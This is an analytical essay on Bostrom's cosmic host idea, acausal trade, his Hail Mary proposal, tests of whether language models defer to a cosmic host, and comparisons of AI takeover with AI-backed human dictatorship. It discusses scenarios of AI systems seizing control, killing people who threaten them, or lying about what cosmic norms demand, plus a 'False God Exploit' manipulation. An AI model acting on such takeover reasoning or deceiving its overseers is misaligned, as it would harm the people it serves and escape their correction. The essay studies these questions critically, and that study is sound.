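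A host that is out of reach needs some other means of influence. Suppose a woman is away on a long voyage and wants her brother to water her garden, but cannot communicate with him. On the way home she will buy him an expensive present, but only if she predicts that he has been watering it. He wants the present and knows how she thinks. If each predicts the other correctly, he waters the garden and she buys the present, even though they have not communicated.

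Bostrom's proposal has the same structure. In the places it controls, the host does something that people or machines elsewhere care about, but only if it expects them to behave in a certain way. Those who understand the arrangement then have a reason to behave that way. In the literature, such exchanges are called acausal trade.

Decision theorists disagree about whether the brother reasons correctly. According to causal decision theory, he should consider only the effects of watering, which cannot change what his sister buys. According to evidential decision theory, he should also consider what his choice indicates about her prediction, so he should water. Whether a distant host gives people a reason to act therefore depends on this dispute. It also depends on how well they can predict the host's decisions. People can hardly model the decisions of an alien superintelligence in any detail,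 and Bostrom accepts that cosmic norms may currently have very little influence on Earth.

Some routes avoid this difficulty. A civilisation out of reach today might later meet a more advanced one, or build a superintelligence that joins the host. A simulator that had refrained from interfering might start to interfere. There can also be intermediaries. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) gives the example of a worker who answers only to a junior manager, who in turn answers to a senior one. The worker should pay some attention to what the senior manager wants, because it will affect how the junior manager reacts.

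### Reasons to respect cosmic norms

Cosmic norms would be rules or cooperative arrangements that the cosmic host upholds, much as clubs, professions and nations have their own norms and the Geneva Conventions contain norms meant to cover all humanity. The prudential reason to respect cosmic norms is that the host may be able to affect us, or things we care about, depending on how we act. Bostrom applied this reasoning in his 2022 notes, where he wrote that one good reason to save a bumblebee that strays into the house is to cooperate "with the great unknown". He thought even a small chance of cosmic cooperation justified some investment, but he denied that this required anyone to calculate the value of a bee and devote a lifetime to rescuing insects.

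He also offers moral reasons, on three alternative grounds. The constitutive ground is that cosmic norms are part of what morality is. Bostrom explains how this could be so in his 2022 notes, where he treats a society's moral norms as the patterns of praise and blame that its members would show if they were slightly idealised, for example if their factual errors were corrected. Communities lie within larger communities, each with its own norms, and the host's norms would be at the top, a level he calls "higher morality". Anyone who thinks torture would be wrong no matter which communities approved of it will reject this ground.

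The derivative ground extends familiar reasons for considerate behaviour and does not depend on that theory. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked for the window to stay open, you may have moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. A guest may have reason to follow the rules of the house, however odd they seem. A new immigrant may have reason to obey a law that he thinks mildly harmful, even if nobody would catch him breaking it.

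These cases differ from humanity's situation. The passengers have said what they want, and the guest and the immigrant chose to come and can usually leave. Humans have received no request from the host and did not choose to enter its house. If the host lives in another universe, it is hard to see how Earth is its house, though the comparison fits a simulator better. The examples also involve small sacrifices, so they support some deference on minor matters but give little guidance about what to do if the host asks for something terrible.

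The epistemic ground is for people who believe that moral truths don't depend on anyone's wishes or agreements. Bostrom asks why our species, with its "idiosyncratic evolutionary trajectory and troubled history", should be better at discovering such truths than a typical member of the host, which would know far more than we do about nearly everything else. That is a fair challenge, but it supports deferring only to what the host believes is right, and a powerful being may know what is right and still want something else.

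The constitutive and epistemic grounds also rest on rival theories of morality, so their support for deference can't simply be added together. They are better understood as a hedge. If morality depends on norms that agents adopt, the host's norms may matter most, and if it doesn't, the host may still know more about morality than we do.

### What a good cosmic citizen does

Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as an entity that respects the host's norms as it grows more capable and reaches technological maturity. He compares humans who build one to parents who raise a child to be a good member of the community. The citizen cooperates, contributes to the common good and does not push too hard for its own way, though it may use some of its resources for its own purposes. If members of the host are in conflict, it might help as a neutral country can in a war, by giving humanitarian aid or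 proposing a settlement.

Humanity may have some say in the cosmic host's norms, but it does not get to decide how much. Bostrom lists possible voting rules, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and more votes for earlier or more powerful civilisations. He thinks humans should not pick the rule they find fairest and insist on it unconditionally.

Bostrom asks humans to defer to a set of norms that may bind every superintelligence, including any that humans build. He does not argue that whichever AI wins power on Earth deserves to rule. An AI that seized control and ignored everyone else's interests could be a very bad cosmic citizen, and he says the host may find an antagonistic or quarrelsome superintelligence undesirable.

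Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence because it would give the host more influence here. A superintelligence could work out the host's norms, understand the reasons for following them, and have the technology to act on them. One that was aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, which would limit how badly its creation could turn out for the host. For the same reason, Bostrom suggests that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that superintelligence never arrives.

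### Forerunners

Deferring to a better judge is an old theme in Bostrom's work. *Superintelligence* (2014) recommended what he called indirect normativity, in which programmers give the machine a way to find the right values instead of writing them down themselves. His main example was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, insofar as their wishes would then agree.

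Bostrom also considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. This could go badly for humans even if the machine succeeded. If morality required maximising pleasure, the machine might turn everything, including people, into matter arranged to produce pleasure. He suggested that people might prefer to give nearly all of the accessible universe to such a project but keep the Milky Way for humanity. One variant would therefore have the machine follow humanity's extrapolated wishes within the limits of what morality permits.

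That December, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) developed a fallback in case nobody works out how to program such goals in time. The machine would follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of them have values fairly close to ours. In one version, it would try to work out what program an alien superintelligence would tell it to run if asked.

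In the version he preferred to explore, the machine's goal is for other superintelligences to make a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Making it takes them very few resources, and in return the machine gives them some influence over what it does. Aliens who care about people in our position could use that influence to have the machine help us. The cookie should be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilisation at our level to find, so that the machine trades with partners who can do something in return.

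For an AI whose main goal has a value *U*₁ of zero or more, he combines the two goals as follows:

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂

Here *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie, γ is the weight on that goal, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in cookies even when *U*₁ is zero. Only AIs that arose independently count, since otherwise an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself.

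Suppose the attempt to give the machine good values fails and *U*₁ is the number of paperclips it makes. Suppose also that the machine controls 10¹¹ galaxies and γ is 0.1. Bostrom says it would give up 10⁹ galaxies to raise *U*₂ by one percentage point. His formula actually gives about 10⁸, because the gain is 0.1 × 0.01, or a thousandth of the total. He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1 per cent of the gains from trade, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 per cent of the influence within that group. This would leave humanity a thousand galaxies by his figure, or a hundred by the corrected one. The argument depends much more on the assumption that such trades work at all than on this error, which hardly matters because many human goals are resource-satiable, meaning that a modest share of the available resources can almost fully meet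 them.

In the Hail Mary paper, deference to aliens was mainly a way to get something humans want, though Bostrom briefly mentioned that sharing influence with other civilisations might be "a nice thing to do for its own sake". By 2022 that had become the central idea. His notes introduced the cosmic host and suggested building AI that wants to be a good cosmic citizen. They added that we might also like it to look after us in our old age, though "a little might go a long way". The 2024 paper added a sustained case for the deference he had already proposed, and suggested that the host may want superintelligence built and may care how soon.

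### A divided or unknowable host

Bostrom acknowledges that a host with many members may have no common norms, and he describes a range from a fully unified host to one whose members work against each other. He suggests several ways they might come to agree. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might drift towards the same values. Nearly all alignment failures might produce AIs with the same goal. Members might also coordinate through contact or by predicting one another. Even enemies can want the same thing, as when two countries at war both wish that a strong enough arbitrator would make them stop.

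Bostrom argues that the lack of convergence among human societies so far is weak evidence about the future, because technology will change the conditions so much. That is reasonable, but it shows only that convergence could happen. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the argument's assumptions as a series of steps and finds several of them weak. Many advanced civilisations may not want to influence the rest of the cosmos, and very different kinds of mind may not reach the same conclusions by reasoning. The analysis also argues that contact, bargaining over influence and acausal coordination would each produce a different kind of norm.

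If common norms exist, humans still have to find out what they are. In 2022 Bostrom offered some guesses: do not harm things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, contribute resources, and be modest and willing to learn. These are sensible, but many people would recommend them without a cosmic host. Deferring to the host's norms adds little where they agree with ordinary decency, and we have no way to tell where they differ. His own appendix on timing contains an example. If we live in a simulation, delaying superintelligence may reduce the computation the simulator needs if the simulation will run until a fixed date, but may increase it if the simulation will run until superintelligence arrives, and nobody knows which applies.

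Bostrom answers that a superintelligence could find out more about cosmic norms. This creates a new danger, because people could not check its findings. It might be mistaken or lying if it said that these norms require something dreadful.

### How language models respond

A follow-up to the 2026 analysis, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, tested whether current AI systems tend to defer to a cosmic host. (ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", a theory of cooperation without contact, and ASI for artificial superintelligence.) The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, describes a panel of six AI delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a spokesman for the cosmic host. The delegates proposed amendments to a 37-clause set of principles for an AI. A model then merged the amendments into two documents, one based on a 10 per cent probability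 of a cosmic host and the other on a 90 per cent probability.

Models from several companies then answered 30 dilemmas, usually three times each, with or without one of these documents in the prompt. They had to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Without a document, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 chose them 7 per cent. The 90 per cent document raised these figures by 17 and 3 percentage points, but GPT-5.1's share fell. With only 30 dilemmas, 17 points is a change in about five of them and 3 points in about one.

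Gemini 3 Pro moved further, by 25 points, when given a document that didn't mention aliens or simulations and contained only principles about choosing policies that similar agents could share. This suggests that the model was responding to the reasoning and not just to cosmic vocabulary. But the new document also lacked a clause in the 90 per cent version that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and that clause had turned several models away from the host in at least one dilemma.

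In a separate exercise, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the paper. The copy instructed to be more sympathetic to Bostrom had essentially given up by about the twenty-fourth turn. In similar conversations, Gemini warned of a "False God Exploit", in which somebody takes advantage of an AI's readiness to defer to higher powers.

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* presents this work as exploratory and notes that language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction and myth. The results probably reflect how companies trained their models in early 2026 more than they reflect cosmic norms. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a more capable AI will defer to a cosmic host without being trained to, which is consistent with Bostrom's advice to design superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen.

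### Repugnant norms and the authority of power

Bostrom has no full answer to what we should do if a superintelligence discovered the host's norms and they were cruel. On the epistemic ground, he could say that our revulsion may be a mistake. On the derivative ground, his most demanding example is a law that the immigrant thinks *mildly* harmful, which doesn't cover cruel norms. His wording leaves room for refusal. He criticises the insistence that human norms must prevail "at all cost", but says only that we can have reason to respect cosmic norms, and other reasons might outweigh that one.

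A deeper difficulty is that Bostrom defines the host by its dominance, and being able to impose one's preferences does not make them right. He raised this objection himself in 2022, asking whether his account came too close to letting the strong do as they please. He replied that norms protecting the weak can arise even where the powerful have more influence, as when one elite faction seeks popular support against another. He added that powerful actors who care about the weak can use their influence to protect them.

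He also suggested that words like "wrong" may refer to the norms we actually have. If so, a society that adopted "might makes right" would not make it true in our sense of the words. This defends human morality against the powerful, but it also seems to weaken the constitutive ground for deferring to the host, because a host with different norms would not determine what is right in our sense either.

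In one case, deferring to cosmic norms could mean deferring to whoever wins on Earth. Bostrom counts superintelligences that humans create as possible hosts. If nobody else existed anywhere, an AI that took over the Earth and spread from there would be the host, because its preferences would dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom does not discuss this case. He could reply that norms are cooperative arrangements, so an AI with no equals would have preferences but no cosmic norms for anyone to respect.

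## Would an AI takeover be worse than permanent human tyranny?

An AI with no equals could rule the Earth permanently, and so could a person or small group kept in power by AI systems. Bostrom doesn't say which would be worse in his 2019, 2024 or 2026 papers, or in any known interview, so readers have to infer his view from what he says about each.

The answer depends largely on the kind of takeover and the kind of tyranny. A takeover could be lethal, where AI systems seize power and everyone dies, or survivable, where they rule but leave people room to live well. A dictatorship without superintelligence relies on surveillance and weaker AI, and never builds anything more capable. A dictatorship with superintelligence has an aligned system that does what the dictator wants.

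Solving alignment could prevent an AI takeover and still make a dictatorship with superintelligence possible. In a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Joe Rogan Experience, Bostrom separated the technical task of making AI do what its creators intend from the political question of whose values it should serve, according to Shortform's summary, *#2525*.

### The lives of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, as opposed to an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might exist later. He considers only "mundane" factors, leaving out simulations, aliens and the cosmic host. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the common comparison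 with Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

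(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40

This means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 per cent. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk.

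The formula has no term for tyranny. It assumes that AI failure kills everyone and that anyone who survives gets a long life of quality *q*₁. A crude way to represent a dictator is to lower *q*₁. If life after launch were half as good as life now, the threshold would fall only from 97 to about 94 per cent. In the 60-year case, the threshold would become negative, so launching would be a loss even with no risk of death. Bostrom does not make this calculation.

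Tyranny can also have its own probability, *y*. Suppose that life now and life after a good launch both have quality 1, that life under the tyrant has quality *q*ₜ, and that he shares the new medicine. The condition becomes

*x* + (1 − *q*ₜ)*y* < 1 − 40/1400

Each percentage point of tyranny counts as much as half a point of universal death if *q*ₜ is one half, and as much as two points if *q*ₜ is −1. Bostrom's formula allows only positive quality weights, which excludes lives worse than death. The table applies the same illustrative numbers to the four outcomes.

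| Outcome | Years left | Quality | Quality-adjusted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal takeover | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Survivable takeover, AI shares its medicine | 1,400 | 1 | 1,400 |
| Dictatorship without superintelligence | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Dictatorship with superintelligence, medicine shared | 1,400 | 0.5 | 700 |
| Dictatorship with superintelligence, medicine withheld | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

By this standard, a lethal takeover is worse than any tyranny in which life is still worth living. If life under the tyrant had a quality of −0.5, the tyranny would be worse, and living longer would increase the harm. Forty years would count as −20, and 1,400 years as −700. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that medicine able to cure all disease and ageing would also make it possible to inflict fates far worse than death.

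Bostrom writes that it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so on his assumptions the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be 100 per cent. In the simple model, a chance of just over 1 in 35 of living 1,400 years gives a higher life expectancy than 40 years for certain. But the AI would have to give people the medicine as well as spare them, because survivors who lived only their usual 40 years would have gained nothing.

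### What human rulers might do

A commenter called cousin_it feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in "inescapable servitude". Another replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do everything better. On that view, a sadistic ruler would still be terrible, but a merely selfish one might provide for everybody because it would cost him almost nothing. Someone on the same side also imagined a comfortable utopia whose inhabitants had been brainwashed into gratitude. cousin_it answered that the powerful want to feel dominant, and someone else pointed to how humans treat animals.

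History partly supports what cousin_it says about motives, but it is a poor guide to rulers who do not need their subjects. Bostrom raised the case of rulers with AI police in a note to his 2019 paper. Past dictators depended on soldiers, officials and workers, so they had reason to exploit people but also to keep them alive and limit their discontent. Machines could remove both reasons, and they would also weaken some of the restraints Bostrom listed in *Superintelligence*, because a ruler with obedient machines needs fewer fellow conspirators and has less to fear from them.

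### How long to wait

The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. While people wait, they continue to die at the rate *m*₀, but safety research reduces the risk of universal death by a fixed fraction each year. If the initial risk is *p*₀ and *r* is the continuous rate of improvement, the best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

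or zero if the result is negative. When research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the best delay is about eight months from an initial risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years from 50 per cent. At 5 per cent, the model favours an immediate launch. It follows from the formula that any wait should end when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the risk was at the start. That is about 19 per cent in this example, and about 3 per cent if research halves the risk every year. Very long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

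Further assumptions change the delays but don't greatly change the pattern. In the case with 50 per cent initial risk, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. Assuming that life after launch is twice as good shortens it to 6.7 years, and adding a realistic aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4. The old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose.

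Bostrom's more elaborate model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the system to study. Progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fast for perhaps a year, and then show diminishing returns. The best pause often lasts a few months or years and comes after the system exists but before full deployment. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version with safety tests, developers launch sooner if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't.

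Repeating the calculation every year would not favor waiting forever, because the risk falls each year while the stopping point stays the same. One reader had worried that the answer would always be to wait again. Bostrom worries about the politics instead, because the people with influence over the launch might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks this is more dangerous if one dominant actor or international body controls the timing.

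In the paper, Bostrom discusses tyranny as a side effect of badly designed pauses in AI development. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries, or chips and algorithms might keep improving so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. An exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military and make coups easier. An agency created to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary halt could become permanent. As in 2024, he prefers a voluntary pause by a leading developer, though he says leading developers are currently only a few months ahead. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

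A commenter objected that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This is a fair answer to the claim that enforcement must lead to tyranny, but Bostrom says only that it might.

He also treats tyranny unevenly, naming it as a possible harm of pausing but not modeling the possibility that a quick launch gives absolute power to whoever controls the first superintelligence. Alignment research does not remove that danger, and may turn some lethal takeovers into dictatorships. That would be better for people now alive if life under the dictator were worth living, but disastrous otherwise.

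### Objections to counting only existing people

The paper alarmed the mathematician Olle Häggström, who responded in *Full speed ahead!* He found its focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make future generations a moral priority. He also argued that Bostrom's stated limits serve as a "deniability clause", and criticised him for saying nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

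On LessWrong, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy children and a world that does not end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. (With a prize of 1,400 years, the simple model needs a chance of success above 3 per cent, so it would reject most such gambles. A larger prize would lower the bar.)

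Bostrom replied that he did not claim the person-affecting stance was "the correct stance or the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He regards it as one possible component of a more complex view, like a party in a parliament of moral theories. Responding to the kind of objection Häggström raised about consent, he told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also conceded that people may quote the paper carelessly, which matters because the surgery comparison is memorable and appears in the abstract without the qualification that it holds from only one moral perspective.

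Another reader noticed that Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so the model treats killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years the same as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom answered that the simple model identifies when life expectancy rises, not whether such a risk is "acceptable". He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to continue, even if the numbers match. By the same arithmetic, a dictator could kill nearly everyone without lowering average life expectancy, provided the survivors lived long enough.

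The most informative criticism came from a commenter who reran the model, assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and 10 per cent yearly progress, the recommended wait grew from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to about 6 per cent. Even modest concern for future people can therefore overturn the advice to hurry. The commenter also found a harmless error in one of Bostrom's tables, which gives 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4.

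### The long-run future

Bostrom had also planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective, but left that for future work that he said "might never get done". His older writings show that the answer could be very different. Häggström quotes his 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. If so, a reduction of one percentage point is worth at least 100 trillion lives, which is more than would be lost in a million years of delay at 170,000 deaths a day. But by the same reasoning, any chance that the delay never ends would also matter enormously.

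By this standard, a lethal takeover is an existential catastrophe because it makes humanity extinct, even if the machines go on to build a great civilisation. Someone who thought the machines' lives could be as valuable as ours might judge it less harshly. Häggström says that Bostrom has not joined those who welcome AIs as humanity's replacement.

A dictatorship that never builds superintelligence is also an existential catastrophe, since permanent stagnation is one by definition. Even with humans in charge, it may be worse than an AI takeover that humanity survives and that lets civilisation keep developing. But the dictatorship might not be permanent. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suspected that totalitarian regimes without superintelligence would eventually collapse, after which humanity could try again. The automated censorship and lie detection that Bostrom described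 in 2024 are a reason to doubt that they would collapse. Still, even a small chance of recovery matters a great deal by this standard, and there is no such chance after extinction.

A dictatorship with superintelligence could reach its full technological potential and still waste most of it. Much would depend on whether the ruler left others free to use resources he did not want. Many past dictatorships changed course when the dictator died, but a ruler with the medicine Bostrom describes might live for 1,400 years or more, and his superintelligence could keep enforcing his wishes after his death. If people survived a takeover by an AI with modest goals, future generations might have more freedom than under such a dictatorship, although they too would depend on a ruler they could not remove.

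### What the cosmic host might prefer

In Appendix A3 of his 2024 paper, Bostrom asks how much the cosmic host would care whether a future superintelligence was aligned with humans, and finds the answer unclear. The host might prefer that humans solve alignment if failures tend to produce AIs that want unlimited resources, or if failures produce many different resource-hungry goals that compete with one another.

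The opposite could hold if nearly all alignment failures produce the same goal and the host consists mostly of AIs that arose from such failures. The host might then welcome another misaligned AI, even a resource-hungry one, because it would want what the host wants. But goals that seem identical can conflict. If each AI wants high reward for itself, a new AI that also wants high reward for itself does little to help the others.

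Bostrom thinks it plausible that the direction of an AI's goals matters less to the host than how cooperative the AI is. Its cooperativeness depends partly on how it makes decisions and partly on whether its goals are resource-satiable. Human goals mostly are, so we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, even though the expected number is the same. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, and would take the gamble if the chance rose to 1.1 per cent. An AI that is nearly satisfied with one galaxy has much less reason to fight for the rest.

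He adds that it may be technically easier to give a superintelligence a goal it can satisfy with few resources than to align it fully with human wishes. Such a goal could help humans as well as the host, since an AI that needs little can easily leave room for others. But even an AI with modest wants might kill people who threatened it.

Bostrom does not apply this analysis to human dictators. By its logic, a cooperative AI that took power but let people live well could be a better cosmic citizen than a superintelligence serving a quarrelsome tyrant. Human rulers may eventually have enough material resources, but no amount would satisfy a wish to have no equals, which would still make cooperation difficult. A dictatorship without superintelligence would also do badly if, as Bostrom suggests, the host wants humans to build one. How the host would regard an AI takeover that killed people depends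 on whether it cares about humans, or sees killing one's creators as a sign of an uncooperative character.

### Whether his views on AI risk changed

Interviewers noticed the change in emphasis before the 2026 paper appeared. Bostrom's July 2024 conversation with the writer Robert Wright, published by NonZero Newsletter (2024), includes a segment titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" Häggström saw hints of support for faster development in Bostrom's October 2025 interview with Jonas von Essen. But he read the 2026 paper as showing that Bostrom still considered extinction from premature superintelligence substantially likely and was now weighing the benefits against that risk.

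Bostrom has continued to support a slowdown at the right moment. According to Shortform, he said in July 2026 that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, though he doubted that competitive pressure would allow it.
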